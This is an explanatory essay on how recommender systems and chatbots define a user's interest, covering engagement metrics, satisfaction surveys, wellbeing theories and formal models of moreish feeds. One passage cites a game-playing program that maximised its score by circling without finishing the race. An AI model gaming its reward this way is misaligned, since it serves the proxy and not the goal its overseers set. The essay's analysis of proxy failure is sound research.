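# Engagement, stated satisfaction and reflective wellbeing as competing definitions of a user's interest

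## Three definitions of a user's interest

Most companies that build video apps, news feeds, music services and chatbots would say they judge what their products offer next by whether it is in the user's interest. That phrase can mean at least three things. Engagement is what the user does with the product. Stated satisfaction is how much she says she liked it. Reflective wellbeing is whether, on reflection, the use was worth it and did her life any good. The three often agree, but when they don't, a product built to raise one may lower another.

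In a hypothetical case, a woman opens a video app after dinner, meaning to stay ten minutes, and stays ninety. When the app asks her to rate the session, she gives it four out of five. The next morning, a little short of sleep, she says thirty minutes would have been better.

The evening went very well as measured by engagement. She watched for nine times as long as she had planned, and a company that goes by viewing time would want to know which videos held her attention so that it could show her more like them. Her stated satisfaction was also high. A rating of four leaves some room for improvement, but it doesn't suggest that the session was too long. On reflection the next morning, she thought the first half hour was worthwhile but would rather have spent the following hour on something else. The ten minutes she had planned would therefore have been too short, so a designer who wanted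 to hold people to their original intentions would also have misjudged her interest.

Her evening rating of four and her morning answer of thirty minutes are consistent, because a session can be good on average and still be an hour too long. In the evening she rated the whole session, roughly as an average, and in the morning she estimated when one more video had stopped being worth it.

### What each definition counts

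Engagement is observed use of a product, such as clicks, viewing time, messages sent or session length. A related measure, retention, is whether the user comes back after a day, a month or longer, or keeps a subscription. Both are easy to record and cover every user. Defining a user's interest by this behaviour assumes that what people choose shows what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. *Revelation of Preferences* (Laffont, 2018) gives the version that goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson: a rational consumer must value any cheaper basket of goods less than the one she picked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives a simpler form: option X ranks at least as high as option Y if the person chose X from a set of options that also contained Y. At the end of every clip, the woman in the example could watch another or close the app.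 She watched another dozens of times, so by this definition, up to minute ninety she ranked one more clip at least as high as stopping.

The company has to infer what she wanted from what she chose, and then what was good for her from what she wanted. Some economists make the first inference safe by definition, treating a preference as nothing more than the ranking implicit in a person's choices, a view that Hausman (2012) describes and criticises. Such critics reply that preferences are states of mind, whereas choices are actions that also depend on beliefs. She may have started the last clip believing that it was short, for example. The inference is also difficult in practice. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) draws on machine learning research to point out that many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour optimal. Ninety minutes of viewing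 could mean that she loves the videos or that she is putting off a phone call.

The inference from what people want to what benefits them is shakier. Gabriel points out that people choose things that harm them because they don't know the effects, are addicted, or give the near future far too much weight. They also learn to want little when they have never had much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry expresses doubt that preference can be tied tightly to both choice and welfare, since people also choose for the sake of others and out of principle. The video case suggests the same dilemma even when altruism isn't involved. If the viewer's preference is whatever she ends up doing, a company can read it off the logs but learns little about what is good for her. The logs are weak evidence of her preference if it is instead what she would stand by. *The Challenge of Understanding What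 Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) builds a formal model of a user with conflicting preferences and argues that mistaking what users do for what is good for them could do damage even at a company that cared only about its users' happiness.

Stated satisfaction is what a user says about an item, answer or session when prompted at or near the time of use, for example through star ratings, thumbs up or down, or one-question surveys. A user can report things that her behaviour doesn't show, such as disliking a video she finished. But she answers only the question she is given. The app's question was how good the session was. If it had been whether she had stayed longer than she wanted, she might well have said yes on the spot, so part of the gap between evening and morning may come from the wording of the question rather than from when she answered.

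Reflective wellbeing covers two easily confused measures. Reflective endorsement is a person's considered judgement, made later and with better information, that the use was worthwhile. A wellbeing score is a result on a tested questionnaire about life as a whole, such as life satisfaction, loneliness or depression. National statistics offices have gathered such scores for years, and by 2023 close to 90% of OECD member countries collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys. The OECD guidelines (2025) distinguish life evaluation (a reflective assessment of one's life or some aspect of it) from affect (a person's feelings, usually at a particular point in time) and eudaimonia (the sense that one is living well and that what one does has meaning).

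A person's life satisfaction score can fail to reflect whether they endorse how they spent their time. A father spends a Sunday evening watching old concert recordings with his daughter, and months later he still thinks of it as time well spent. His life satisfaction was seven out of ten the week before and seven the week after. One evening is a tiny part of what the scale covers, so the unchanged score doesn't mean the scale is faulty. A score can also rise while a person regrets how they spend their time. A student's life satisfaction climbs from five to seven over a term because she has made friends, but she still regrets the two hours a night she spends on an app. If the company behind the app tracked only the scores, it might attribute her improvement to the app.

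A user's sincere endorsement of a choice doesn't show that it was the best one for them, because they might have endorsed the alternative too. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. If he would never have regretted the party either, then judging by regret alone would imply that each evening was better than the other. His solution is to count the preferences he would have had in both cases and compare their strength. If he would have been mildly glad of the party and is very glad of *King Lear*, then reading was better. A company therefore learns rather little from a survey in which most users report no regrets, unless it also knows how they would have felt about spending the time differently.

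### The theories behind the measures

These measures reflect an older disagreement about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Parfit sorted the answers into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes this division as now standard and argues against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry uses the division but warns that it can hide other ways of sorting the views. For judging products, it helps to divide the desire theories further, because people's actual desires and the desires they would have with better information call for different measures.

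Hedonism holds that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, valued a pleasure by its duration and intensity. By that measure, ninety mildly pleasant minutes are better than thirty unless tiredness the next day cancels out the difference. The encyclopedia entry raises an objection with a story about a soul choosing between eighty years of a full human life and the life of an oyster, barely sentient and faintly pleasant, for as long as it likes. If Bentham was right, the oyster's life would be the better choice if it lasted long enough, but many people would turn it down however long it lasted. Ratings during or just after a session and survey questions about recent feelings are the closest measures of pleasure a product has, but they are not very close. A rating of four out of five may reflect how well made the videos were,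 or how the evening compared with what she expected. The things people enjoy may also have no single feeling in common for a scale to measure.

On theories of actual desire, a person is better off to the extent that she gets what she wants. One motive for these theories is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that would give anyone who plugged in whatever experiences she liked best. Someone who wanted to write a great novel would have the experience of writing one without getting what she wanted. The other motive is historical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, economists came to see wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences that choices could reveal, because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare. The engagement definition comes directly from this view. It fits the theory only where behaviour expresses desire, and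 only on the simplest version, which adds desires up one by one.

Parfit gives a counterexample to the view that wellbeing is the sum of fulfilled desires weighted by strength. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection, which you can always fulfil at once. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. You would rather not be an addict, but that preference is weaker than each morning's craving, and there will be thousands of mornings. On the summing view, accepting the offer would make your life much better, which is hard to believe. Leaving out any desire that the person would prefer not to have doesn't solve the problem. A person in agony would also prefer not to have her desire to be out of that state, so her agony would not count against her life. Parfit instead suggests counting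 only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole, and ignoring local ones such as the craving. The wish for one more clip after forty minutes of watching is local. The view that half an hour of an evening is about right for videos is much closer to global, and viewing time doesn't measure it. A desire theorist can therefore use the woman's judgement the next morning, rather than her viewing logs, to decide what was in her interest.

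Global preferences may still rest on ignorance. The encyclopedia entry describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk over working outside as a cook or gardener, two lives of which he has no conception. According to informed-desire theories, the best life is the one a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Reflective endorsement is the natural measure for this, since by morning the woman knows how long she stayed and how she slept, although it is disputed whether her morning self has a better claim to speak for her than her evening self. But one formulation of the theory, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, requires much more: full pertinent information, a calm mood and no errors of reasoning. According to the entry, there is no easy way to work out what someone would prefer under those conditions. Anyone who tries has to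 correct the preferences that people show and so, as Gabriel notes, is no longer simply observing them. In a version of John Rawls's grass-counter case, a brilliant mathematician who understands all her options wants above all to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her.

Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for a person whether or not she wants them. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his bads include being deceived or manipulated. If an app manipulated its user into spending an hour that she enjoyed and never regretted, an objective list theorist can still say that it acted against her interest. A common objection is that such lists are elitist. Defenders can include autonomy on the list, and they can add that a theory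 of what is good for people doesn't permit anyone to impose it on them. Imposing it would be paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for her own good. Wellbeing scores are the usual proxy for objective goods, and a loneliness questionnaire does touch on friendship, but the scores are still people's reports of how their lives seem to them. The OECD treats subjective wellbeing as only one component of wellbeing, alongside health, knowledge, safety and social connections. A life satisfaction question is arguably closer to measuring global desire, since it prompts a person to compare her life with what she wants from it.

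Parfit doesn't choose among these theories. He ends by suggesting that each may be only half right, and that what is good for someone may be to have knowledge, love or worthwhile activity while strongly wanting those same things. If so, no single measure could be enough even in principle, because a company would have to establish both that the hour was worth something and that the user wanted it.

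### How a definition gets into a product

A definition of a user's interest has practical effects once software optimizes for it. In a feed, a ranking system scores the candidate items for a user and shows the highest-scoring ones first. The score is usually based on a prediction about the user, such as how likely she is to watch a video to the end or press the like button. A system that instead predicts whether she will be glad the next day that she watched a video will order the videos differently, provided that it has enough next-day answers from users to learn from.

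Companies choose between versions of a product by running A/B tests, in which they assign users at random to version A or version B and compare the groups on some measure. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck comes from the change in the product. Suppose, with invented figures, that A plays the next video automatically and B pauses after half an hour. Sessions average sixty minutes under A and forty-five under B, and both groups rate them 4.0. The next day, 50% of group A and 65% of group B say that the time was worth it. The test has accurately measured the effect of the pause, but A does better on engagement, B does better on reflective endorsement, and the two tie on stated satisfaction. The test also provides some of the evidence missing in the *King Lear* case, about the evening people would otherwise have had, but only as an average drawn from other people.

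Chatbots get their habits largely from preference training. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual procedure: raters compare candidate answers and say which they prefer, and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In many systems a second model learns to predict these preferences and supplies the training signal. The raters need not be the users. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that current techniques rely mainly on the average ratings of groups of raters, so an assistant may be trained on the judgments of people who never had the user's problem. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, observe that the mechanism does not favour any particular system of values. The mathematics would also allow a developer to train on what users thought a month later. But Anderson and colleagues argue that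 training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, and preferences at the end of a turn are plentiful and easy to collect, while later outcomes are sparse and noisy.

All of these numbers serve as proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what one cares about. A proxy can be reliable while people only monitor it, then fail once software is optimised to raise it. Gabriel describes a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. The score had been a fair sign of racing well, but the program learned to score highly by going in circles and never finished the race. Viewing time, ratings and questionnaire scores can fail in the same way. Whether a number is a proxy at all depends on one's theory of wellbeing. Someone who believed that a person's good consists in getting whatever she picks, moment by moment, could regard the woman's choices as very nearly her good itself.

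Anyone who judges a product by its users' interest has to specify whose verdict counts, when it is given and what information it is based on. The verdict might come from the user, a paid rater, a researcher with a questionnaire or the company. It can also change over time, even when the person and the facts stay the same. Many people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50, and a plan for next week's screen time may differ from tonight's choice in the same way. New information can change the verdict too. After ninety minutes, the woman with the video app knew she had enjoyed herself and rated the session a four. By breakfast she also knew how she had slept, and said she would have preferred thirty minutes, though she still didn't know what she would have done with the other hour.

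## Inferring interest from clicks, watch time and return visits

A video company knows the woman in the example mostly through her logs, which record the clips she opened, how long she watched each one, what she liked or shared, and when she came back. To order tomorrow's feed, the company has to use these logs to give a single score to each clip it might show her.

### From actions to a score

A clip's score usually combines several predictions. A statistical model estimates from past behaviour how likely this user is to finish the clip, like it, comment on it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen for that action and adds up the products. With invented figures for two clips, the sum might look like this:

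| Action | Weight | Probability for a cookery lesson | Probability for a celebrity quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the clip | 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Likes it | 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Comments on it | 10 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| **Score** | | **0.60** | **1.03** |

The quarrel ranks first, although the user is more than twice as likely to like the lesson. Comments contribute 0.60 of the quarrel's score of 1.03. If the company gave comments a weight of 1, the lesson would rank first by 0.51 to 0.49, and the quarrel moves ahead only when the weight exceeds 1.4. The company can check its probabilities against what users go on to do, but not its weights, because clicks don't show how much a comment is worth to the person who writes it. The weights therefore contain much of the company's view of what is good for the user, whether or not anyone there thinks of them that way.

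In 2023, Twitter published a set of weights that its ranking system applied to the predicted probability of each user action. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1, a reply 13.5, a reply to which the post's author then responded 75, and a report −369. One expected reply therefore counted as much as 27 expected likes, whether the reply was friendly or hostile.

Companies have also replaced one measure of behaviour with another after deciding that the first was a poor proxy for users' interest. In 2012 YouTube moved from rewarding clicks towards rewarding watch time, because misleading titles and thumbnails could attract clicks to videos that people soon abandoned. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly conversation among friends and family, over passive viewing. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people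 to spend less time on the site as a result.

Watch time also needs correcting. Someone who gives up halfway through a twenty-minute video records ten minutes of watch time, while someone who loves a one-minute clip and plays it three times records only three. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers adjust for the length of the video, count the share of it that a person watched, or count only clicks that led to sustained viewing. Users further complicate the inference when they try to influence their recommendations. Earlier research cited in the paper found people liking or hiding posts they had no strong feelings about, because they believed this would shape what they saw later.

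What people click also depends on what the software has already shown them, so a company that trains its ranking on past clicks is partly learning from its earlier rankings. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the MusicLab experiment, in which participants evaluated songs by unknown artists in a list ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that happened to do well early moved up the list, where more people noticed and downloaded them. The same songs fared very differently in identical runs of the experiment, and their quality, as measured in a control condition, was a poor predictor of their eventual popularity.

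### Clicks on things people turn out not to want

The prediction step also involves a judgement about the user's interest, because someone has to decide how to label the past behaviour the statistical model learns from. The simplest labels are 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Training on these labels raises the predicted probability for items similar to any the user clicked, even those she regretted opening.

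Zou and colleagues use the term "tolerance" for cases where someone opens an item out of curiosity, realises that it doesn't interest her, and carries on for a while anyway. To find out how common this is, they ran two surveys through CSDN, a large Chinese community for software developers. After dropping people who were unaware of recommender systems in their daily lives, they kept 5,556 of 6,644 responses to the first survey and 2,879 of 3,864 to the second. The questions described situations without mentioning tolerance. In the first survey, 94% said they had at some time hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59% said they felt frustrated, annoyed or robbed of their time when they had spent a good while on an item before finding that it didn't interest them, and 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform where this kept happening.

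The 94% is not very informative, as nearly anyone would admit to having hesitated once. The 70% is a forecast about a hypothetical situation, and the question's wording rather invites a yes. People also threaten to leave services and then stay. Zou and colleagues therefore examined behaviour, using logs from the shopping site Taobao (about 143,000 users in each of two periods) and the short-video app Kuaishou (between 26,000 and 27,000). On Taobao, they counted a click as tolerance if the user didn't then buy the item, save it or put it in her basket. On Kuaishou, they counted watching a smaller share of a video than was normal for that user. On both services, users who showed more tolerance in one week were more likely to be less active the next.

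This evidence is weaker than it looks, at least for Taobao. The researchers measured activity there by the number of items clicked, and tolerance by the number of items clicked without any follow-up. A person who clicks unusually often one week will score high on both and will probably click less the week after, however good the recommendations were. The tolerance measure also includes a lot of harmless browsing. Someone who looks at forty tents, intending to buy one in the spring, is counted as having tolerated all forty. The Kuaishou measure avoids the problem of unusually active weeks, but a person who is tiring of the app for some other reason might well watch less of each video first and fewer videos later.

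The experiments are more persuasive because they changed only the labels. Zou and colleagues worked with a Chinese video service that has tens of millions of active users and had labelled every click as a success. Under the new rule, a click was a success only if the user then watched a larger share of the video than their own average. For two groups of 80,000 users, the model learned from the remaining clicks as refusals. For two more groups of the same size, it learned from them as weak successes, which counted for less the further the viewing fell below the user's average. Each group's test lasted seven days and had a control group of similar size.

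The outcome was next-day retention, the share of one day's users who were active again the following day. It rose by an average of 0.67% and 0.36% in the two groups where the shallow clicks counted as refusals, and by 0.15% and 0.58% in the two where they counted as weak successes. Total viewing time fell by between 1.2% and 1.8% in three of the groups and hardly changed in the fourth. The daily changes in retention varied widely. The group that averaged 0.15% had one day at −1.82% and another at +2.70%, and the published tables give no margins of error. But retention was up on 21 of the 28 daily readings and all four averages were positive, so a small real gain seems more likely than not. Zou and colleagues suggest that the lost viewing time was mostly wasted. That may be right, though they didn't measure satisfaction or regret in the experiment.

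### Why a longer session can be better or worse for the user

In those tests, people mostly watched less and came back slightly more, which would be odd if viewing time were a straightforward measure of what users get out of a service. A model by Kleinberg and colleagues shows how this can happen. They introduce it with the example of a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach.

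Their user has two selves. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a far-sighted self weighs up whether staying is worthwhile. Items arrive one after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the far-sighted self while she still wants to be there.
- W is what she could have got from the same time spent elsewhere. The net gain from an item she wants is therefore v − W.
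- q is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the span of her interest.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. They call this moreishness.

A session falls into two parts. During the first part she is getting something out of it. If q is 0.9, she has a one-in-ten chance of having had enough after each item, so this part lasts ten items on average, or 1/(1 − q) in general. Her expected gain from it is (v − W)/(1 − q). Then she is done, but she can leave only when an item fails to catch the impulsive self. The expected number of extra items is p/(1 − p). They bring her nothing, and each costs her the W she could have had elsewhere. Adding the two parts gives

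expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The far-sighted self also decides whether to open the app. She knows roughly what a visit will bring, including her own impulses, and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

The table shows the results for v = 1.5 and W = 1. The top row is for a feed with no moreish content.

| p | q | Expected items per session | Expected utility |
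|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| 0 | 14/15 | 15 | 7.5 |

Suppose the company gradually makes its feed more moreish and runs an A/B test at every step. Sessions lengthen each time, rising from 10 items to 15 overall, so every test looks like a success. Over the same steps, the user's utility falls from 5 to 0, and any further rise in p makes her quit. Her sessions are therefore longest just before she leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

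The last row also has sessions of 15 items, but here the company has found content that holds her considered interest for longer, and she is 50% better off than at the start. A company that measures only session length can't distinguish this feed from the one that leaves her with no benefit.

Even without moreishness, a longer session can bring a user less utility if the content has a longer span but a lower value. For example, she may need a string of instructional videos to get what she came for when one short video would have been enough. If p stays at 0, so that she never continues on impulse, and q stays at 14/15 but v drops to 1.2, the session still lasts 15 items. Her utility is 3, which is less than the 5 she got from ten better items.

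Moreishness isn't always bad for her, because the things that make a clip hard to leave can also make it good. Suppose that v rises by 0.4 for each unit of p, starting again from v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. Her utility then climbs from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, where sessions last 11 items. Beyond that, sessions keep lengthening but her utility falls, reaching zero at about 18.6 items. Engagement is a good guide to her interest until p reaches 0.5, but the company can't tell from session length when that happens. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a safe target if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. A library of recorded lectures might come close to meeting those conditions, but an endless feed of short clips from millions of strangers probably wouldn't.

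The company in the model aims only to make its users happy, but the result depends on which of a user's two selves counts. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the far-sighted self's preferences as the person's actual ones and the impulsive self as an obstacle, which they acknowledge is an assumption. If the impulsive self's enjoyment also counted, it would have to be added to the utility column, and the 15-item feed at p = 5/6 might then score well.

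Engagement logs may be both ambiguous and skewed toward quick, emotional reactions. Lerman argues that these reactions are more frequent than considered responses and more consistent from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. A company that rewards its engineers for accurate predictions will therefore get software that is best at predicting reactions. Hers is a position paper, and she supports this step more by argument than by measurement. But it suggests that more data of the same kind won't help much, because the additional clicks will mostly be reactions too.

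A company can learn about users' interests by changing the product and observing how they respond. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting breaks. A person who still wants to watch will carry on after the break, whereas one who has been staying on impulse gets a chance to leave. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, the feed was probably moreish. Autoplay has the opposite effect because it removes a moment when the user's far-sighted self might have stopped watching. If it lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest tracking how many people switch on optional breaks. If that number rises while the company is tuning its feed for engagement, users are defending themselves against the changes.

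The number of thumbnails on the screen matters for a similar reason. If each has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive click, ten together have a 65% chance of triggering at least one. Adding thumbnails gives the user's far-sighted self a wider choice but lets it choose less often. In most of the cases Kleinberg and colleagues computed, the number of options that maximised engagement was higher than the number best for the user, though they also constructed an exception.

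### What the user would otherwise have done

The session model describes when users leave. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) covers which item they choose, and gives much more attention to what they would have done otherwise. In the paper's model, each item has some enrichment, which is what the user really wants from it, and some temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest weighted combination of the two. Her later ratings also combine them, but the paper assumes that she gives enrichment more weight when rating than when choosing.

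Recommending whatever is most enriching may not be the remedy, because people may not watch it. One of the three researchers in effect tried this on himself when he joined Netflix in the days of DVDs by post. He ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, and sent it back unwatched four months later. He eventually saw it on a fifteen-hour flight.

Suppose a user picks the option with the most pull, where temptation counts for three quarters of pull and enrichment for one quarter, with both scored out of ten. A documentary has enrichment 8 and temptation 2, so its pull is 3.5. A science show has 6 and 6, for a pull of 6. Cat videos have 2 and 9, for a pull of 7.25. Her alternative to the service is an online gambling site, with enrichment 1, temptation 6 and a pull of 4.75. If the service recommends only the documentary, she gambles and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends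 only the science show, she watches it and gets 6. If it recommends both the science show and the cat videos, she watches the cat videos and gets 2. Adding the cat videos makes her worse off, which could not happen if people always chose what was best for them.

Anwar and colleagues prove that a company that knew all these numbers would do best to recommend, at each step, the item that leads to the most enrichment on average, counting what the user does both on and off the service. That policy will sometimes send her away. In exam week, for example, her alternative might be revision, with enrichment 9, temptation 1 and a pull of 3. All three shows have a stronger pull, so the service would serve her best by recommending nothing, or something dull enough that she went back to her notes.

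Anwar and colleagues tested the policy on a thousand simulated users choosing among 250 items. It produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation alone or enrichment alone. When the service's items were on average more enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks or even temptation alone did better than ranking by ratings or enrichment alone, because it kept people away from something worse. When the alternatives were more enriching, ranking by clicks did harm by keeping people away from them. So a company can't tell whether high engagement is good for its users without knowing something about their lives outside the product, which its logs don't record. The researchers propose using short surveys to find out.

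The policy's win is weak evidence in its favor, because the simulated users behaved exactly according to the theory, which gave a method derived from that theory a large advantage. A second test used data from MovieLens, a film-rating site with about 32 million ratings, but the site has no record of which films anyone was offered. Anwar and colleagues had to reconstruct the offers, and they assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. Nobody has yet shown with live users that a company can estimate enrichment and temptation separately and accurately. Anwar and colleagues also say that the model fits services like YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to play, better than social feeds, where seeing a post and consuming it are nearly the same thing.

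### Whether return visits settle the matter

Return visits seem to be better evidence of a user's interest than clicks or watch time. When the woman in the example decides on Thursday whether to open the app, no clip is playing and she remembers how Wednesday went. Anwar and colleagues mention work by Agarwal and co-authors that uses the probability of return as a behavioural proxy for long-term satisfaction. The session model includes the same idea by having only the far-sighted self decide whether to visit.

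The arithmetic gives it some support. Suppose v stays at 1.5 and q at 0.9, but W varies because people differ in what else they could be doing. With no moreish content, anyone whose W is below 1.5 has reason to visit. If p rises to 5/6, only those with a W of 1 or less still do. If the company had instead raised q to 14/15, nobody would have left. Average session length among visitors might look healthy in either case, but the number of visitors would fall only in the first. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend looking at both measures, and longer sessions together with fewer visits are the warning sign.

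The same arithmetic shows that a return visit is weak evidence of how much a user benefits. For a user whose W is 0.9, the feed without moreish content gives a utility of 6 per session, and the feed with p at 5/6 gives 1.5. With the second feed, she loses three quarters of the benefit but still has a reason to come every time. Retention can show that a visit is better than no visit, but a company could make its product much worse before retention fell.

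Return visits are also hard to work with. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) notes that they are rare compared with clicks, they come late, and any single recommendation is only partly responsible for them. A person may come back on Friday because of a video on Tuesday, a notification or an unexpectedly free evening. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), which covers platforms such as Pinterest, describes the same difficulty and says it leads many existing methods to rely on clicks and saves instead.

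Both papers respond by looking for a quicker signal that is associated with returning. The 2026 paper studies people who were active on at most one day in each of two successive weeks, and counts a success if they are then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. It searches their sessions for behaviour that is unusual for that person and tends to come before such a change. One kind of exploration within the service was associated with a faster return, and the paper accepts it as a valid proxy for long-term engagement. *Save, Revisit, Retain* ranks highest the items that a user is likely to save and later revisit, on the view that such revisits often signal satisfaction.

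A ranking built like this measures the user's interest only indirectly. It uses exploration as a proxy for returning, and returning as a proxy for having found the service worthwhile. Exploration correlates with returning but may not cause it, since a user with a free week might do more of both. If the company redesigns the product to increase exploration, people may explore more without returning more often. I think most people would agree that saving an item and coming back to it is better evidence of a user's interest than opening whatever comes next, because it takes two decisions on separate occasions. But people also save recipes they never cook and go back to look at things they can't afford.

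A larger problem is that people return for reasons that have little to do with whether the last visit was worth it. Zou and colleagues cite earlier research that lists habit, compulsion and a lack of alternatives. Habit undermines the argument from the session model, which assumes that the far-sighted self decides whether to open the app. Someone who opens it out of habit in every lift and queue skips that decision. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation out of their model and say that future work should add it. They also note that clips can reach people through other sites or messages from friends, so viewing starts before the far-sighted self can refuse.

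Lock-in can also bring people back to a service they dislike, without any lapse of self-control. A man who has kept ten years of photographs on one service, or a musician whose bookings all arrive through it, may think carefully each month about leaving and still stay, despite finding the feed dreadful. Their return visits show that leaving would be worse for them than staying. Subscription figures have the same weakness when cancelling is a nuisance. Retention is more informative where people can leave easily, so a company could start by studying new users, who have stored little and know few people there.

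Return visits are hardest to interpret when a user's friends use the same product, because their presence is a real benefit and also a reason to put up with a bad one. Suppose five friends plan their weekends on an app that all of them find tiresome. Each would rather the group used text messages, but anyone who left would miss the weekend, so all five keep opening the app every Friday. The company's logs show 100% weekly retention for the group, just as they would if all five were delighted with the app.

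## Asking users of feeds whether they are satisfied

A single question from the app could distinguish the five friends from five people who love it. But a company can't ask everyone about every clip, so it has to predict most of the answers from a few. Those predictions depend on which question it chose and who replied.

### From a few answers to a score for every clip

Companies that use surveys in ranking generally choose a question, show it to a small sample of viewers, train a statistical model to predict everyone else's answers, and use the predictions in ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop where 18 specialists from industry and academia discussed such methods. Five of the seven platforms represented there already used surveys about individual items.

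Feeds that ask users whether they are satisfied get few answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of the screen on about 0.5% of views, and viewers can choose Satisfied, Dissatisfied or Uncertain. Viewers click on fewer than 2% of these prompts, so the company collects fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views.

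Which views a survey asks about also matters. Kuaishou's question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. This gives the viewer something to judge, but the survey misses videos that people swiped away at once, probably including many they liked least. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, avoided this by placing questions at random points in a feed, whether or not the person had skipped the video. A playable thumbnail reminded people which video the question was about.

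Users who reply to a satisfaction survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose a company questions 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. Forty heavy users reply, 32 of them satisfied, and ten light users reply, four of them satisfied. The raw satisfaction rate is 36 out of 50, or 72%. If each light user's answer counts four times, to make up for their lower response rate, satisfaction drops to 60%. Bakhshi and colleagues made this kind of correction using age, region, activity and time on the platform. Such weights can correct only for differences that the company has recorded, so the error remains if people of every age and activity level reply mainly when a video has annoyed them.

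The company then trains a model on the answers. Bakhshi and colleagues treated the top two points of a five-point scale as a yes and the bottom two as a no. They dropped neutral answers, which had made the model worse at separating the other two groups. The model's inputs include the platform's existing predictions of what the user will do, such as whether she will like the video. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar model for short videos on Facebook. A company choosing its weights can use survey answers to at least estimate how well a comment or a like predicts that the viewer will say yes. But the model can't detect dissatisfaction that isn't reflected in its inputs.

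Finally, the prediction has to affect the order of the feed. Bakhshi and colleagues adjust the existing score according to p, the predicted probability of a yes:

- If p is above 0.76, the video gains a fixed boost, α.
- If p is below 0.38, it loses β × (0.38 − p).
- Between the two thresholds, its score stays the same.

The cookery lesson and the celebrity quarrel in the earlier example scored 0.60 and 1.03. Suppose that p is 0.80 for the lesson and 0.18 for the quarrel, and the company sets α at 0.3 and β at 0.9. The lesson rises to 0.90, the quarrel falls to 0.85, and the lesson ranks first. If α were 0.1, the lesson would reach only 0.70 and the quarrel would still rank first. So even with the survey, the company has to decide how much weight to give the answers relative to clicks.

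Li and colleagues change the ranking model instead. They train a small, separate set of parameters on the questionnaire answers so that the far more numerous clicks don't outweigh them. They then use pairs of videos, one with a better answer than the other, to adjust the main model towards giving the preferred video a higher score. Once the system is running, the platform ranks videos by the main model's score alone, with no separate survey term.

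### The wording decides what the company measures

What users say about a video can depend on whether the feed asks if they enjoyed it, if it was worth their time, or if they want more like it. A man who watches a five-minute video about unblocking a sink might say that he didn't enjoy it and doesn't want more, but that it was worth his time because the sink now drains. Someone else might enjoy a video about a celebrity quarrel and want more, but say that it wasn't worth the time. A hedonist would care most about whether viewers enjoyed the video, and a desire theorist about whether they want more. The question about worth comes closest to measuring reflective endorsement, except that viewers have to answer it on the spot.

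A person can have conflicting reactions even to a single post. In 2022 Meta reported that some Facebook users liked a post and then asked to see fewer posts like it.

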